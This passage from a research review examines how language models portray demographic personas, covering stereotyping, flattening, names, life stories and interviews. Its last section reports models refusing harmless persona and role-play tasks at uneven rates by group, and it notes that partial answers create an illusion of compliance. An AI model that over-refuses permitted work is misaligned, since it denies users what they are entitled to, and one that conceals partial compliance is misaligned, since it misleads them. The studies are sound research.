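Neither marked words nor the exaggeration score measures whether a portrayal is accurate. Wang and colleagues tested the accuracy of portrayals with 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. They used four models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models based on Llama.

Wang and colleagues asked people with each identity a set of questions, and asked people without it to answer as they imagined a member would. Each model then answered 100 times in the role. The researchers counted a model as misportraying a group when its answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. Closeness can be measured in different ways, so they used six measures. Two compared the wording of the answers, two compared embeddings, and two compared ratings on a five-point scale.

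With four models and six measures, each identity had 24 comparisons on the question "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?" and 48 on two political questions. These are the numbers in which the model was significantly closer to the outsiders:

| Identity | What it is like | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
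| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |

On the political questions, models also sounded more like outsiders than members in 27 of 48 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 of 48 for women. The six measures overlap, so 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 23 separate experiments would be. But the measures often gave conflicting results, which makes the consistent ones more believable.

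Surprisingly, white people had the highest count on the first question. Wang and colleagues again suspect that the cause is training text written by outsiders. White Americans seldom mention their own race, and outsiders often discuss people who are nonbinary or have impaired vision. Models may therefore misportray any group that outsiders describe more often than its members do, whether or not the group is disadvantaged.

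Wang and colleagues measured flattening by checking how much each set of 100 answers varied in phrasing, meaning and ratings. On almost every measure, every model's answers varied less than those of the group's human members. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five possible ratings. The labels also affected greetings. GPT-4 opened replies with "Hey girl!" or "Hey sis" when playing a Black woman and tended to use "Hey buddy" when playing a white man.

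Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, looked for a subtler sign that a model is describing a group as an outsider would. Psychologists have found that people use more abstract language for behaviour that fits a stereotype and more concrete language for behaviour that doesn't. For example, someone who thinks of Germans as punctual might say that a punctual German "is reliable" but that a late one "missed the 8:15". People are also expected to stereotype their own group less, so a model playing a millennial should describe millennials more concretely than a model playing a baby boomer does.

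In one study, six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families wrote short texts about people such as a German who is always on time, a German who is not always on time, and a German who hates mice. Each model wrote as an ordinary assistant and as 11 political or generational characters. Playing a character changed the wording but had little effect on how abstract the text was. Models playing a member of a generation described that generation much as they did in other roles.

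Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts were stereotyped, because all were fairly abstract. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Llama models averaged 3.06 for concreteness and the Qwen models 2.92, compared with 3.35 for Reddit users describing stereotypes that were true of themselves. But the models wrote about hating mice, which is not a stereotype of Germans, about as abstractly as they wrote about punctuality, which is, so the abstractness looks more like bland prose than prejudice. The finding about millennials is better evidence of stereotyping, because it suggests that the voice was the same whether or not the character belonged to the group. None of the 11 characters had a specified ethnicity, gender or disability, so it is unclear whether this holds for the groups in the other audits.

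### When the label changes what the character can do

A stereotype can affect a character's abilities as well as its manner. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Shashank Gupta and colleagues (2024) gave models demographic identities and set them reasoning problems. Sommerauer and colleagues summarise the result as a drop in accuracy for some minority personas. One model playing a Black person said it couldn't solve a problem because the problem required mathematical reasoning. The model could do the mathematics, so it must have treated inability as part of the role.

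This failure would matter a great deal in practice sessions, because a student teacher who rehearses with a simulated Black pupil could learn to expect less of real Black pupils. It is also hard to defend as realism, since the prompt gave the person's race but no information about their education.

Newer models seem less affected, at least on simple tasks. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B with those of real Americans from six groups, defined by age and ethnicity. The tasks were answering commonsense questions and judging the sentiment of a text. Adding a persona that matched the respondent's group changed accuracy very little. Accuracy did drop in some cases with Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B, and older Black respondents were among the worst affected.

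Yang and colleagues also had the models label social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful while playing 21 characters, each defined by one trait. They measured agreement between characters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Characters of different races agreed at 0.84 in GPT-OSS and 0.83 in Mistral, but only 0.64 in Qwen3. Characters with different politics agreed least, at 0.81 in GPT-OSS, 0.57 in Mistral and 0.52 in Qwen3.

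The characters could sound very different while choosing the same label. In all three models, those with no formal education wrote much simpler explanations than those with higher education. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, who found no misportrayal when participants and models judged whether messages were offensive. A task with a few fixed answers leaves little room for caricature to show, so a researcher who looked only at the labels would miss any caricature in the explanations. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model will play a member of a group well.

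### From a job to a group

*Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined which groups models choose when given a job, whereas the audits so far specified the group and examined the character. The researchers had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium generate over 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, without specifying race or gender, and compared the profiles with official labour statistics.

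The models often gave workers in the same occupation the same gender or race. DeepSeek and Mistral made every worker in the typical occupation the same gender. Gemini varied race much more than the other models, but 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96% of its cooks were Hispanic. On average across occupations and models, Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 percentage points and Asian workers by 12, while White workers were underrepresented by 31 points and Black workers by 9. Many occupations had almost no Black workers.

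Part of the shortfall in white workers may come from how workers are counted. The official categories overlap, so one worker can appear in two of them, but the models gave fewer than 1% of their characters more than one racial label. If the statistics count a cook as both Hispanic and white, a model that labels the cook only as Hispanic will seem to have left out a white cook.

Some results ran against stereotype. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most of their chefs women. In Gemini, 85% of software developers were women, compared with 20% in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that attempts to reduce bias overcorrected. It is unclear whether models overrepresent women in general. At the median occupation, the pooled estimate of women's share is 6.1 points too low, while separate estimates for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek are 7 to 11 points too high.

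This matters for anyone who wants the model to invent a particular individual. A model that makes nearly every engineer the same gender, whether or not that is accurate, may be just as repetitive when it picks a job for a neighbour. The audit can't confirm that, because it tested which demographics models choose for a given job, not which jobs they choose for a given demographic, and it had no Middle Eastern category.

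### Survey answers from newer models

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested more recent models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama 3. They had each model answer survey questions as a person with a given demographic profile, then compared the answers with those of real respondents in an American survey of social attitudes and an international survey of values.

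They measured how strongly identity predicts a person's answer with a statistic called η² (eta squared):

η² = variation between groups / total variation

η² is 0 if knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer and 1 if it fully determines the answer. Chen and colleagues subtract the η² of real people from the model's. A positive difference means that group identity predicts the model's answers better than it predicts real people's.

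The result was positive for nearly every question and group. In the most extreme case, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. The excess was typically much smaller, mostly between 0.03 and 0.14. When the grouping was by country, which is closest to the neighbour example, nearly all of 32 comparisons showed significant exaggeration in both Claude models and the larger Llama.

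Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of flattening, but flattening within groups can produce the same result. Suppose the variation between groups is 1 and the variation within them is 9, so η² is 0.1. If a model gets the differences between groups exactly right but reduces the variation within them to 1, η² rises to 0.5. A model can therefore overstate how much of the variation identity explains just by making the members of each group too similar.

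Larger models did not exaggerate less. Sonnet 4.6, the more capable of the two Claude models, generally exaggerated more than Haiku 4.5, and the smallest Llama was among the models that exaggerated least. Playing a person also did not help models predict that person's answers. On the American survey, no model was more accurate than a table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the international survey, every model was at least 11 points less accurate than the table.

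The models did much better at estimating how a whole population would answer, particularly when Chen and colleagues asked for a probability for each option instead of a single reply. A model can estimate roughly how many Americans distrust banks and still portray one of them unconvincingly. The population-level finding agrees with the more hopeful results of Argyle and colleagues, who matched overall voting patterns with GPT-3.

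In October 2026, *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* reported on four small models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano. Each model played 12 characters who differed in race, gender and age, and rated each character's reactions to 600 headlines on six scales, such as happy to unhappy and calm to angry. In 82 of the 84 statistically significant differences between Black and white characters, the Black character's reaction was more negative.

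The difference remained when the headline was unrelated to race, and when the prompt stated whether the headline was true. In one example, GPT-5.4 mini played a 25-year-old man reading a debunked story that an MI5 agent had confessed to assassinating Princess Diana. The man reacted more negatively if he was Black. Asian and female characters also tended to react more negatively than white and male ones, but the effect of age varied between models.

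The study had no human respondents, so it can't show how real Black and white Americans would react to the same headlines. It assumes that race should make no difference, which is reasonable for a headline about Princess Diana but less so for one about policing. The gloomy reactions also contrast with the glowing self-descriptions in the earlier audits. A model may describe a Black woman as radiant and resilient but still make her react less happily to the news, so a positive self-description doesn't guarantee fair treatment in other tasks.

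### What the audits have not tried

None of these audits covers the largest current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The results of Chen and colleagues give no reason to expect that size alone will solve the problem. Newer training methods might, but someone would have to test that.

The audits of the newest models resemble role-play the least, because they collect survey answers and emotion ratings. Of the audits discussed here, the most recent one in which models describe themselves at length as members of named ethnic groups is by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, who tested models from 2024. We therefore can't assume that a current model still uses "abuela" as often as GPT-4o did, or that it has stopped.

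All the measurements also come from single replies. Cheng and colleagues note that their score could be applied to the full text of a longer exchange, but they didn't try it. Over a twenty-minute chat, the neighbour might gain individual details, such as a job and a bad knee, or might keep repeating the same stereotypes.

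## Whether individual detail removes the caricature

A surname is about the smallest individual detail a prompt can contain. "Play Mr. Haddad" still hints at where the neighbour's family comes from, but his origin is no longer the only thing in the request. Researchers have tested details ranging from names to two-hour interviews with real people. The case for playing an individual depends on some of this detail displacing the stereotype.

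### A name instead of a label

Lutz and colleagues combined each of the three ways of assigning a role (direct, third person and mock interview) with each of the three ways of signalling the group (label, form-like category and name). They tried the nine resulting kinds of prompt on 15 groups, each defined by one of five ethnicities and one of three genders. The names were a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez", with "Mx." for nonbinary people. Five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families wrote self-descriptions and social media bios. The models also answered 100 survey questions as members of eight of the groups.

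All five models used fewer marked words in their self-descriptions with either names or the interview format. Fewer Black characters mentioned "resilience" or "strength", and fewer non-white characters mentioned "heritage" or "culture". The number of marked words also varied less between groups. Replacing a label with a name cut the standard deviation by 3 to 11 words, depending on the model. On the other measures, such as variety within a group, the gaps between groups shrank consistently only in the two OLMo models.

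Labels also led models to write some Hispanic characters' replies in languages other than English, although every prompt was in English. When Lutz and colleagues told OLMo-2-32B to "think of" a Hispanic person, software classified 98.8% of the self-descriptions as non-English, compared with 72.2% when the prompt began "You are". For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 69.5% and 36.5%. Many replies mixed languages, such as a bio that included "Coffee, libros, y buena vibra", but the software assigned each reply only one language. Many Hispanic Americans mix Spanish and English, but hardly any would do so in answer to nearly every English question. Using names instead of labels brought the rate close to zero. The interview format did the same in four of the models, but in the smallest Llama the rate was 12.6%, higher than with a direct label.

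The survey answers gave a different result. Lutz and colleagues compared simulated and real answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other. For OLMo-2-7B, the best model, the distance was 0.14 with a direct label, 0.12 with a label in the interview format, and 0.14 with names in every format. Random answers scored 0.25.

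So names reduced the stereotyped vocabulary without making the opinions more accurate, possibly because the models sometimes didn't infer the demographic group from the name. A model that plays Ms. Garcia as its default persona will use fewer marked words, but only because it isn't portraying a Hispanic woman. A good portrayal could also lower the marked-word count, so we can't use the count alone to tell the two apart.

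Larger models did not do better. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B had the most marked words and the least variety, and both matched the survey answers worse than random guessing. In 88% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single answer. That answer was often the group's most common one, so the model had some information about the group but portrayed it as unanimous. Five models from three families are too few to attribute these results to size, since the families also differ in their training.

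### Why a name might work, and how it misfires

Wang and colleagues blame misportrayal on labels that often come from outsiders, so they expected names to work better. People often sign their posts and articles, so a name like Darnell Pierre tends to appear next to text written by someone with that name. Using the name could therefore steer the model towards the way members of that person's group write.

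The test used two names for each of four groups: Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Names often brought the models' answers closer to what Black participants said about themselves, but a gap remained, and Llama 2 playing Black men was an exception. Names helped less reliably for white characters.

A name can also lead a model to portray the wrong group. Lutz and colleagues took surnames from American census data, and the models they tested sometimes treated names common among Black Americans as French. One response, for example, described a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. Surnames also can't show that someone is 80, blind or nonbinary. Wang and colleagues found that nonbinary people and people with impaired vision were among those models misportrayed most consistently.

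The neighbour's name suggests details that the user left open, such as his religion. Karim is probably from a Muslim family, whereas the Coptic pharmacist from Cairo might be called George. If the model always picks Karim, it brings back part of the stereotype.

### More randomness, or no group at all

Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce flattening by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If zᵢ is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is:

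pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose there are only two possible words, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 1.4, the probabilities are about 83% and 17%. Over many words, choosing the less likely word more often makes the answers more varied.

At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began producing nonsense strings such as "cutramTes". Because these counted as unusual phrases, its answers finally contained as many unusual phrases as people's did, but they were still less varied on the other three measures. A higher temperature makes every unlikely word more likely, whether it expresses a minority opinion or means nothing.

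Wang and colleagues' other remedy, for researchers who want only a wide range of ideas, was to leave the demographic group out of the prompt. They compared demographic labels with personality types, star signs, political leanings and short character sketches by crowdworkers, one of which begins "i have a cat named george". In every model, at least one of these alternatives produced as wide a range as race, gender, age or disability. The sketches did best in three of the four models, although one measure overstated their range because the models often included details from the sketches in their answers.

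This remedy isn't available when a user asks for a Middle Eastern man. But the result suggests that details such as a cat and a favourite meal can make characters differ in ways that a group label doesn't.

### Life stories written by a model

In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) tried giving the model a whole life story. They asked models to continue an answer to "Tell me about yourself", without specifying any group, and collected about 10,000 replies. In one, someone in their 60s remembers growing up poor in the backwoods with a mother who spent the grocery money for the day before payday on roses at 29 cents a stem.

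To use the stories in a survey, they first had to work out whom each one described. They asked the model to answer demographic questions as each character, several times over, which gave a probability for each trait. They then scored how well a character fitted a real survey respondent by multiplying the probabilities of that respondent's traits:

fit = P(trait 1) × P(trait 2) × … × P(trait k)

If a character answers "65 or over" 80% of the time and "woman" 90% of the time, the character's fit with a 70-year-old woman is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For each respondent, the model answered the survey in the role of a character whose story fit well, with the respondent's real demographic details added to the story.

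With Llama 3 70B, the best-fitting stories brought the answers closer to real ones than demographic descriptions did on all three Pew surveys tested. The gains were small. On one survey, the Wasserstein distance from the human answers fell from 0.238 with the better demographic prompt to 0.227 with the stories, while two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.057. The 18% and 27% improvements the paper highlights are relative to stories assigned at random. With the other model, Mixtral 8x22B, the best-fitting stories did worse than a plain demographic biography on two of the three surveys.

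Moon and colleagues also tried the reverse order, giving the model the demographic traits first and having it write a life story to fit them. This is closer to the neighbour example, where the user supplies the label and the model has to invent Karim. These stories did better than the plain biography in three of six comparisons and worse in the other three. When a model derives a life story from a label, it may only be elaborating on that label.

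The life stories also left the differences between groups about the same. On the survey with results broken down by group, the distance was 0.233 for white respondents and 0.311 for everyone else, and 0.200 for people under 50 and 0.303 for those aged 65 and over. The stories still improved on demographic prompts for each of these groups.

A bigger obstacle for chatbots is that the method uses base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. Moon and colleagues found that chat models gave short, evasive answers when asked for a life story, and that their characters did only positive and helpful things. Those were 2024 models. Current ones can write longer stories, but their characters may still be too nice. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) still used base models when it extended the method to longer, interview-style life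 stories, which a model checked for consistency.

### Two hours with a real person

The best evidence that detail can displace a stereotype comes from interviews with real people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on society, with follow-up questions based on their answers. The average transcript was about 6,500 words long.

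The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each person's answers from different amounts of information, without access to the answer it is predicting.

| Information in the prompt | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
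| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers, repeated two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always guessing the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. Demographic traits therefore gave the model almost no useful information about the individual, and neither did a paragraph in the person's own words about their background and personality.

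Park and colleagues also tested for stereotyping directly by checking whether a simulation agreed more with the real person or with a prediction from the person's age, gender, race and politics. Simulations based on the short self-description agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points, while those based on the interview and survey answers agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points. The extra information also roughly halved most of the statistical distortions the researchers measured, such as too little variety and too close a link between people's ideology and their other opinions, but it eliminated none of them. It didn't help the model predict how people would behave in games played for money.

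The result for short self-descriptions is awkward for anyone who wants to play Karim, since a description of his job, his sofa and a few habits is also roughly a paragraph long. Predicting a real person's opinions is harder, though, than playing an invented man believably. Knowing that someone works nights reveals little about his confidence in Congress, but it can make his account of the weekend more believable.

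The full two hours of interview were also unnecessary. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Bullet-point summaries did nearly as well as full transcripts, so most of the benefit came from facts and not from people's wording. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

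The gains were uneven across groups. With demographic prompts, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups. Adding interviews and survey answers cut this gap to 5.2 points. The groups differed by the same amount in how consistently they repeated their own answers. Interviews alone did not reliably narrow the ideological gap, and they widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points. The racial gap never exceeded 3.6 points, and the gap between men and women was close to zero throughout.

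### What followed the interviews

People often quote an earlier figure from this project, that the interview-based simulations were 85% as accurate as participants' own repeated answers, and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still cites it. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing the most common answer scores 75% by the same calculation. The current best simulation scores 92%.

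Later attempts to build "digital twins" of real people have done less well on unfamiliar material. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), a paper from a company that sells audience simulations, reviews a set of twins that reached about 88% of the human ceiling on one test. In a follow-up with new material, the twins' responses tended to drift back towards the average, and their correlation with those of the people they copied was only about 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. If detail about a real person helps so little on a new subject, a few invented facts about Karim may not affect what he says once the conversation moves away from night shifts and sofas.

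Simulating a population is easier and doesn't seem to need individual detail. The European system uses no interviews or individual records, yet in opinion surveys it got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 80.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. The Claude models estimated answers to new questions more accurately than the European system did.

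Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, tested when detailed characters improve such estimates. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet infer characters from people's film reviews, shopping histories or survey answers. Thirty characters then stood in for each group, and the researchers compared their average answers with the real group's, using this distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |simulated share − real share|

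A distance of 0.15 means 15% of the answers would have to change for the two sets to match. On the General Social Survey, a single label such as "You are Male" gave a distance of 0.151. Characters based on shopping histories had a distance of 0.163, and those based on film reviews 0.169. Part of the problem was that Claude had to guess each shopper's demographic traits, so a woman's purchases could be used to represent men. When Lee and colleagues used the true traits to assign characters to groups, the results improved considerably.

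Characters based on answers to the same survey did even better. When the researchers built them from answers to 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, they beat the label in all three runs, for example by 0.111 to 0.131. Small groups gained the most. So the details helped when they came from the right people and concerned related subjects.

Lee and colleagues also had Claude invent characters for each group without any data, as a chatbot does with the neighbour. These characters did worse than the single label on four of the five surveys, which is a reason to doubt that a model's invented details bring a character closer to the real group. The result doesn't make them worse characters, because thirty stereotyped men can match a group's average opinion better than thirty believable ones.

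### When the label outlasts the detail

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues concluded that race stayed dominant even in full profiles, but their measurements are a little more encouraging. Their fullest prompt gave age, gender, job, birthplace and relationship status as well as race. The models' score for variety rose from 1.621 with race alone to 1.713 with the full profile, which closed about a third of the gap with the human participants' 1.910. Their score for how unusual each racial group's self-descriptions were fell from 0.453 to 0.314, closer to the human score of 0.105. The added details were the sort that a form asks for, and included none of the character's opinions or recent experiences.

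However, adding more facts about a character doesn't solve the problem. *The Chameleon's Limit* tested eight models with 1,144 characters, each defined by 26 attributes, including demographics, hobbies and appearance. When the characters introduced themselves, 89% mentioned their gender and 86% their country, but only 30% mentioned their age and 23% their social class. The models kept the most visible labels and dropped much of the rest. A neighbour described as Lebanese, 58, short of money and keen on chess might still come across mainly as Lebanese.

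The characters also resembled one another. Depending on the model, between 6% and 80% of real respondents to a personality questionnaire had at least one simulated character with similar answers, and adding more characters barely raised that share. Further training for role-play made this worse in both cases the researchers examined. In one, the share fell from 47% to 16%, and the trained model gave the neutral answer 84% of the time.

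Characters can be alike without being stereotyped, though. A character's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's judgements about moral dilemmas. Conservative and liberal characters gave similar judgements, which is inaccurate in a different way from caricaturing every conservative.

Models can also caricature the individual details. *The Chameleon's Limit* compared characters assigned a high level of a trait with those assigned a low level. The two groups differed enormously in the five general-purpose and role-play models that followed their personality instructions most closely, and in two others that scored nearly as high. The gap was more than six standard deviations for every model above the paper's threshold for faithfulness, and 13.7 for Qwen3-32B. Psychologists would call a gap of two huge. Human actors told to play someone very shy would probably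 exaggerate too. Still, if the notes on Karim say that he dislikes phoning shops, the model may make him terrified of telephones.

Letting Qwen3-32B reason before it answered made little difference, and it covered the same 64% of real respondents either way. But the test gave it little to reason about, because the researchers had already specified the characters and answering a questionnaire takes little planning. The study also left out the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

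### From questionnaires to conversations

Survey results are the least relevant to the neighbour, because the user doesn't ask him to rate his confidence in banks. Self-descriptions are more relevant, since the model has to choose what to mention, but they invite more talk of identity than a chat about the weekend does. Such a chat would contain fewer clichés to begin with, so names and interview prompts may reduce them less.

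Results don't even transfer reliably from one questionnaire to another. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, the model that produced the most similar personalities also gave the widest range of answers on moral dilemmas. A developer therefore can't infer from a personality test whether Karim works in conversation.

One advantage of conversations is that they accumulate detail. A fifth of an average interview transcript from Park and colleagues is about 1,300 words, and a long chat can easily reach that length. By then the model can draw on details such as Karim's mother, the width of his front door and his grievance against a shop. But the model made these details up, whereas the interviews recorded facts about real people's lives. If the model opened with stereotypes such as fourteen cousins and a lamb, its later replies will build on them.

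The details may also have less effect as the chat goes on. In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the numbers computed in each layer of a model as it played 500 survey respondents. These numbers differed widely between respondents in the middle layers but became similar again in the later ones, just before the model produced its answer. The researchers argue that an identity given in a prompt also fades over long stretches of text, making the characters more alike.

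Their remedy is to add the identity inside the model, at a chosen layer, for every token:

new state = old state + identity vector + random noise

The identity vector represents a trait such as religion or social class, and the noise makes simulated people with the same traits differ. In four open models, using both brought answers closer to those in the World Values Survey and made them more varied. The method suits Karim poorly, because the vector strengthens group traits that a model already tends to exaggerate, and random noise doesn't supply individual details such as a reason to be tired on a Saturday. The experiments used survey questions, so they didn't test the claim about long texts.

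If the details do fade, a simpler option is for the developer to repeat the notes about Karim in the prompt every few turns. The notes would have to be updated as the conversation moved on, or Karim might still complain about the sofa after the user had helped him get it through the door.

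## Whether a refusal or a flawed portrayal does more harm

Giving a character individual detail weakens a caricature but doesn't remove it, so a model that agrees to play a Middle Eastern neighbour will sometimes still stereotype him. If the model declines, it avoids a flawed portrayal, but the user doesn't get the role-play they asked for. The case for declining depends on the flawed portrayal doing more harm than the refusal.

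### How often models refuse

In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians tried writing with ChatGPT and Bard, and the models refused some of their requests for material in their own voices. One woman asked for a comic monologue about Asian women, and the model replied that it was "committed to fostering a respectful and inclusive environment". Another participant pointed out that the model had readily written a monologue as a white man. These comedians wanted to decide for themselves what was offensive, as they do with their own drafts.

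Those models are no longer in use. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured false refusals more systematically, testing 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 15 personas, such as a Black person, a Muslim person and a transgender woman. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or how offensive it is. The prompts asked how a member of the group would label the text, so the models never had to speak as a member of that group. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers paired each text with ten random combinations of persona and prompt wording.

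These are the percentages of prompts that some of the models refused:

| Model | Logic | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 12.6 | 35.7 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1 | 1.6 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0.2 | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1 | 7.7 | 13.2 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 14.7 |

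Refusals almost disappeared in the newer Llama and Qwen models but became more common in Gemma 2. The personas caused nearly all of Gemma 2 9B's refusals on the offensiveness task, since it hardly ever refused when the prompt mentioned no group.

Models also refused to play some groups more often than others. The average refusal rate across models and tasks was 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a white person and a little over 8% for Muslim and transgender people, but only 4.3% for a man and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. The high rate for white people suggests that any mention of race can trigger a refusal, whether or not the group is a minority.

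To separate these influences, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which has this form:

odds of refusal = exp(constant + model + task + persona + wording)

The odds of refusal are the probability of a refusal divided by the probability of an answer. The coefficient was 2.62 for a Black person and 0.06 for a man, so the odds were exp(2.62 − 0.06), or about 13, times as high for the Black person. Switching from the logic task to the offensiveness task multiplied the odds by exp(4.16), or about 64. The choice of model mattered most. The persona makes little practical difference in a model like Qwen2.5 32B, which never refused, because multiplying near-zero odds by 13 still leaves them near zero. The researchers conclude that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas.

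One of their results is less reassuring for role-play, where the model writes freely. When the prompt let models answer in their own words, Gemma 2 9B refused 40% of the offensiveness prompts and Qwen1.5 32B refused 52%. These open-ended prompts made up about a third of the total, so they account for nearly all of the two models' refusals. Some of these may not have been refusals, because the researchers' software counted any reply that began with "No," and some prompts were questions beginning "Would a …", which "No" could answer.

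In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to role-play. Each prompt began "You are a" and described one of 627 American women by race, age, education, religion and reproductive history. The model then answered a 20-item questionnaire about the stigma of having had an abortion. In the current version of the study, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and two open models never refused. Llama 3.1 8B refused for 8% to 10% of the women in each run of the survey.

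Llama refused to play some groups of women far more often than others. Over three runs, it refused at least once for 61% of the women who hadn't finished high school, compared with 4% of those with some college education. The rate was 8% for white women, 18% for Black women and 75% for women whose race the survey recorded as "Other". The reason given in some refusals was that the request involved a minor, which is plausible because the youngest characters were 15 to 18. In others, it was that the survey's own answer options were stigmatising.

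The models that complied gave answers that differed from those of the real clinic patients used as a reference. Of the four kinds of stigma that the questionnaire measures, worry about other people's judgement was the lowest among the patients but the highest in most of the models' answers. Four of the five models also portrayed Black women as worrying more than white women, whereas the patients' answers suggested the opposite. The patient survey dates from 2013, so it is an imperfect standard for today. GPT-5.4 never refused, so checking only for refusals would not have revealed any flaws in its portrayals.

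Other studies suggest that the groups most affected vary from model to model. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) put user biographies before requests on political topics. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of the time when the user seemed to be Indigenous and 25% to 31% of the time for every other race. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused most often when the user seemed to be white, at 22%. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), older models refused requests about Jews and Muslims more often than requests about any other religious group. Neither study involved role-play, but the self-introductions in *The Chameleon's Limit* did. In that study, HER-32B cited a policy against stereotyping when it refused to play someone with an intellectual disability.

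A character's identity can also affect what the model will let that character say. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models for jokes told by a member of one group about a member of another, then swapped the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes by a wealthy person about a poor one 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. GPT-4o's refusal rates for white and Black speakers differed by 43.8 points. Many of the requests were openly hostile, such as a joke attacking someone for being stupid, so some refusals were justified, and many people think mocking the poor is worse than mocking the rich. Kim and colleagues object that the models were treating identity as a sign of bad intent. For a novelist, the practical effect is that the model restricts what rich characters can say more than what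 poor characters can.

### How users react to a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans rate replies to requests that might or might not be harmless. In one example, the participant wanted some classic jokes, either for a coffee-table book or to rework them into something offensive. The reply was one of these:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
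- a redirection to a safer, related topic
- a vague, partial answer that didn't mention refusing
- a full answer

People liked the full answer best and the flat refusal least, and the motive they were asked to imagine made almost no difference. Among the ways of refusing, the partial answer had the smallest negative effect, less than half that of a flat refusal. Explanations and redirections fell in between.

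The requests weren't for role-play, but each style has a counterpart in the neighbour example. Offering to discuss how a man from the region might spend his weekend would be a redirection. A partial answer would be harder to defend. The model might play a man with no background and let the user believe this was the neighbour they had asked for. Zheng and colleagues describe their partial answers as creating an illusion of compliance, and people may well rate such a reply highly because they haven't noticed what is missing.

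Recent models also tend to refuse on moral grounds. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. In 70% of refusals, the models called the request wrong or harmful, while in only 6% they cited their rules. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%. In 39% of refusals, the models offered a useful alternative.

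A stern tone may suit a refusal to help with a violent crime. If a model used the same tone to decline to play a neighbour, it would suggest to a user rehearsing a friendly conversation that there was something wrong with wanting one. Li and colleagues studied only the wording of refusals, so their work doesn't show how much this would bother people.

### How people judge a model that uses their language

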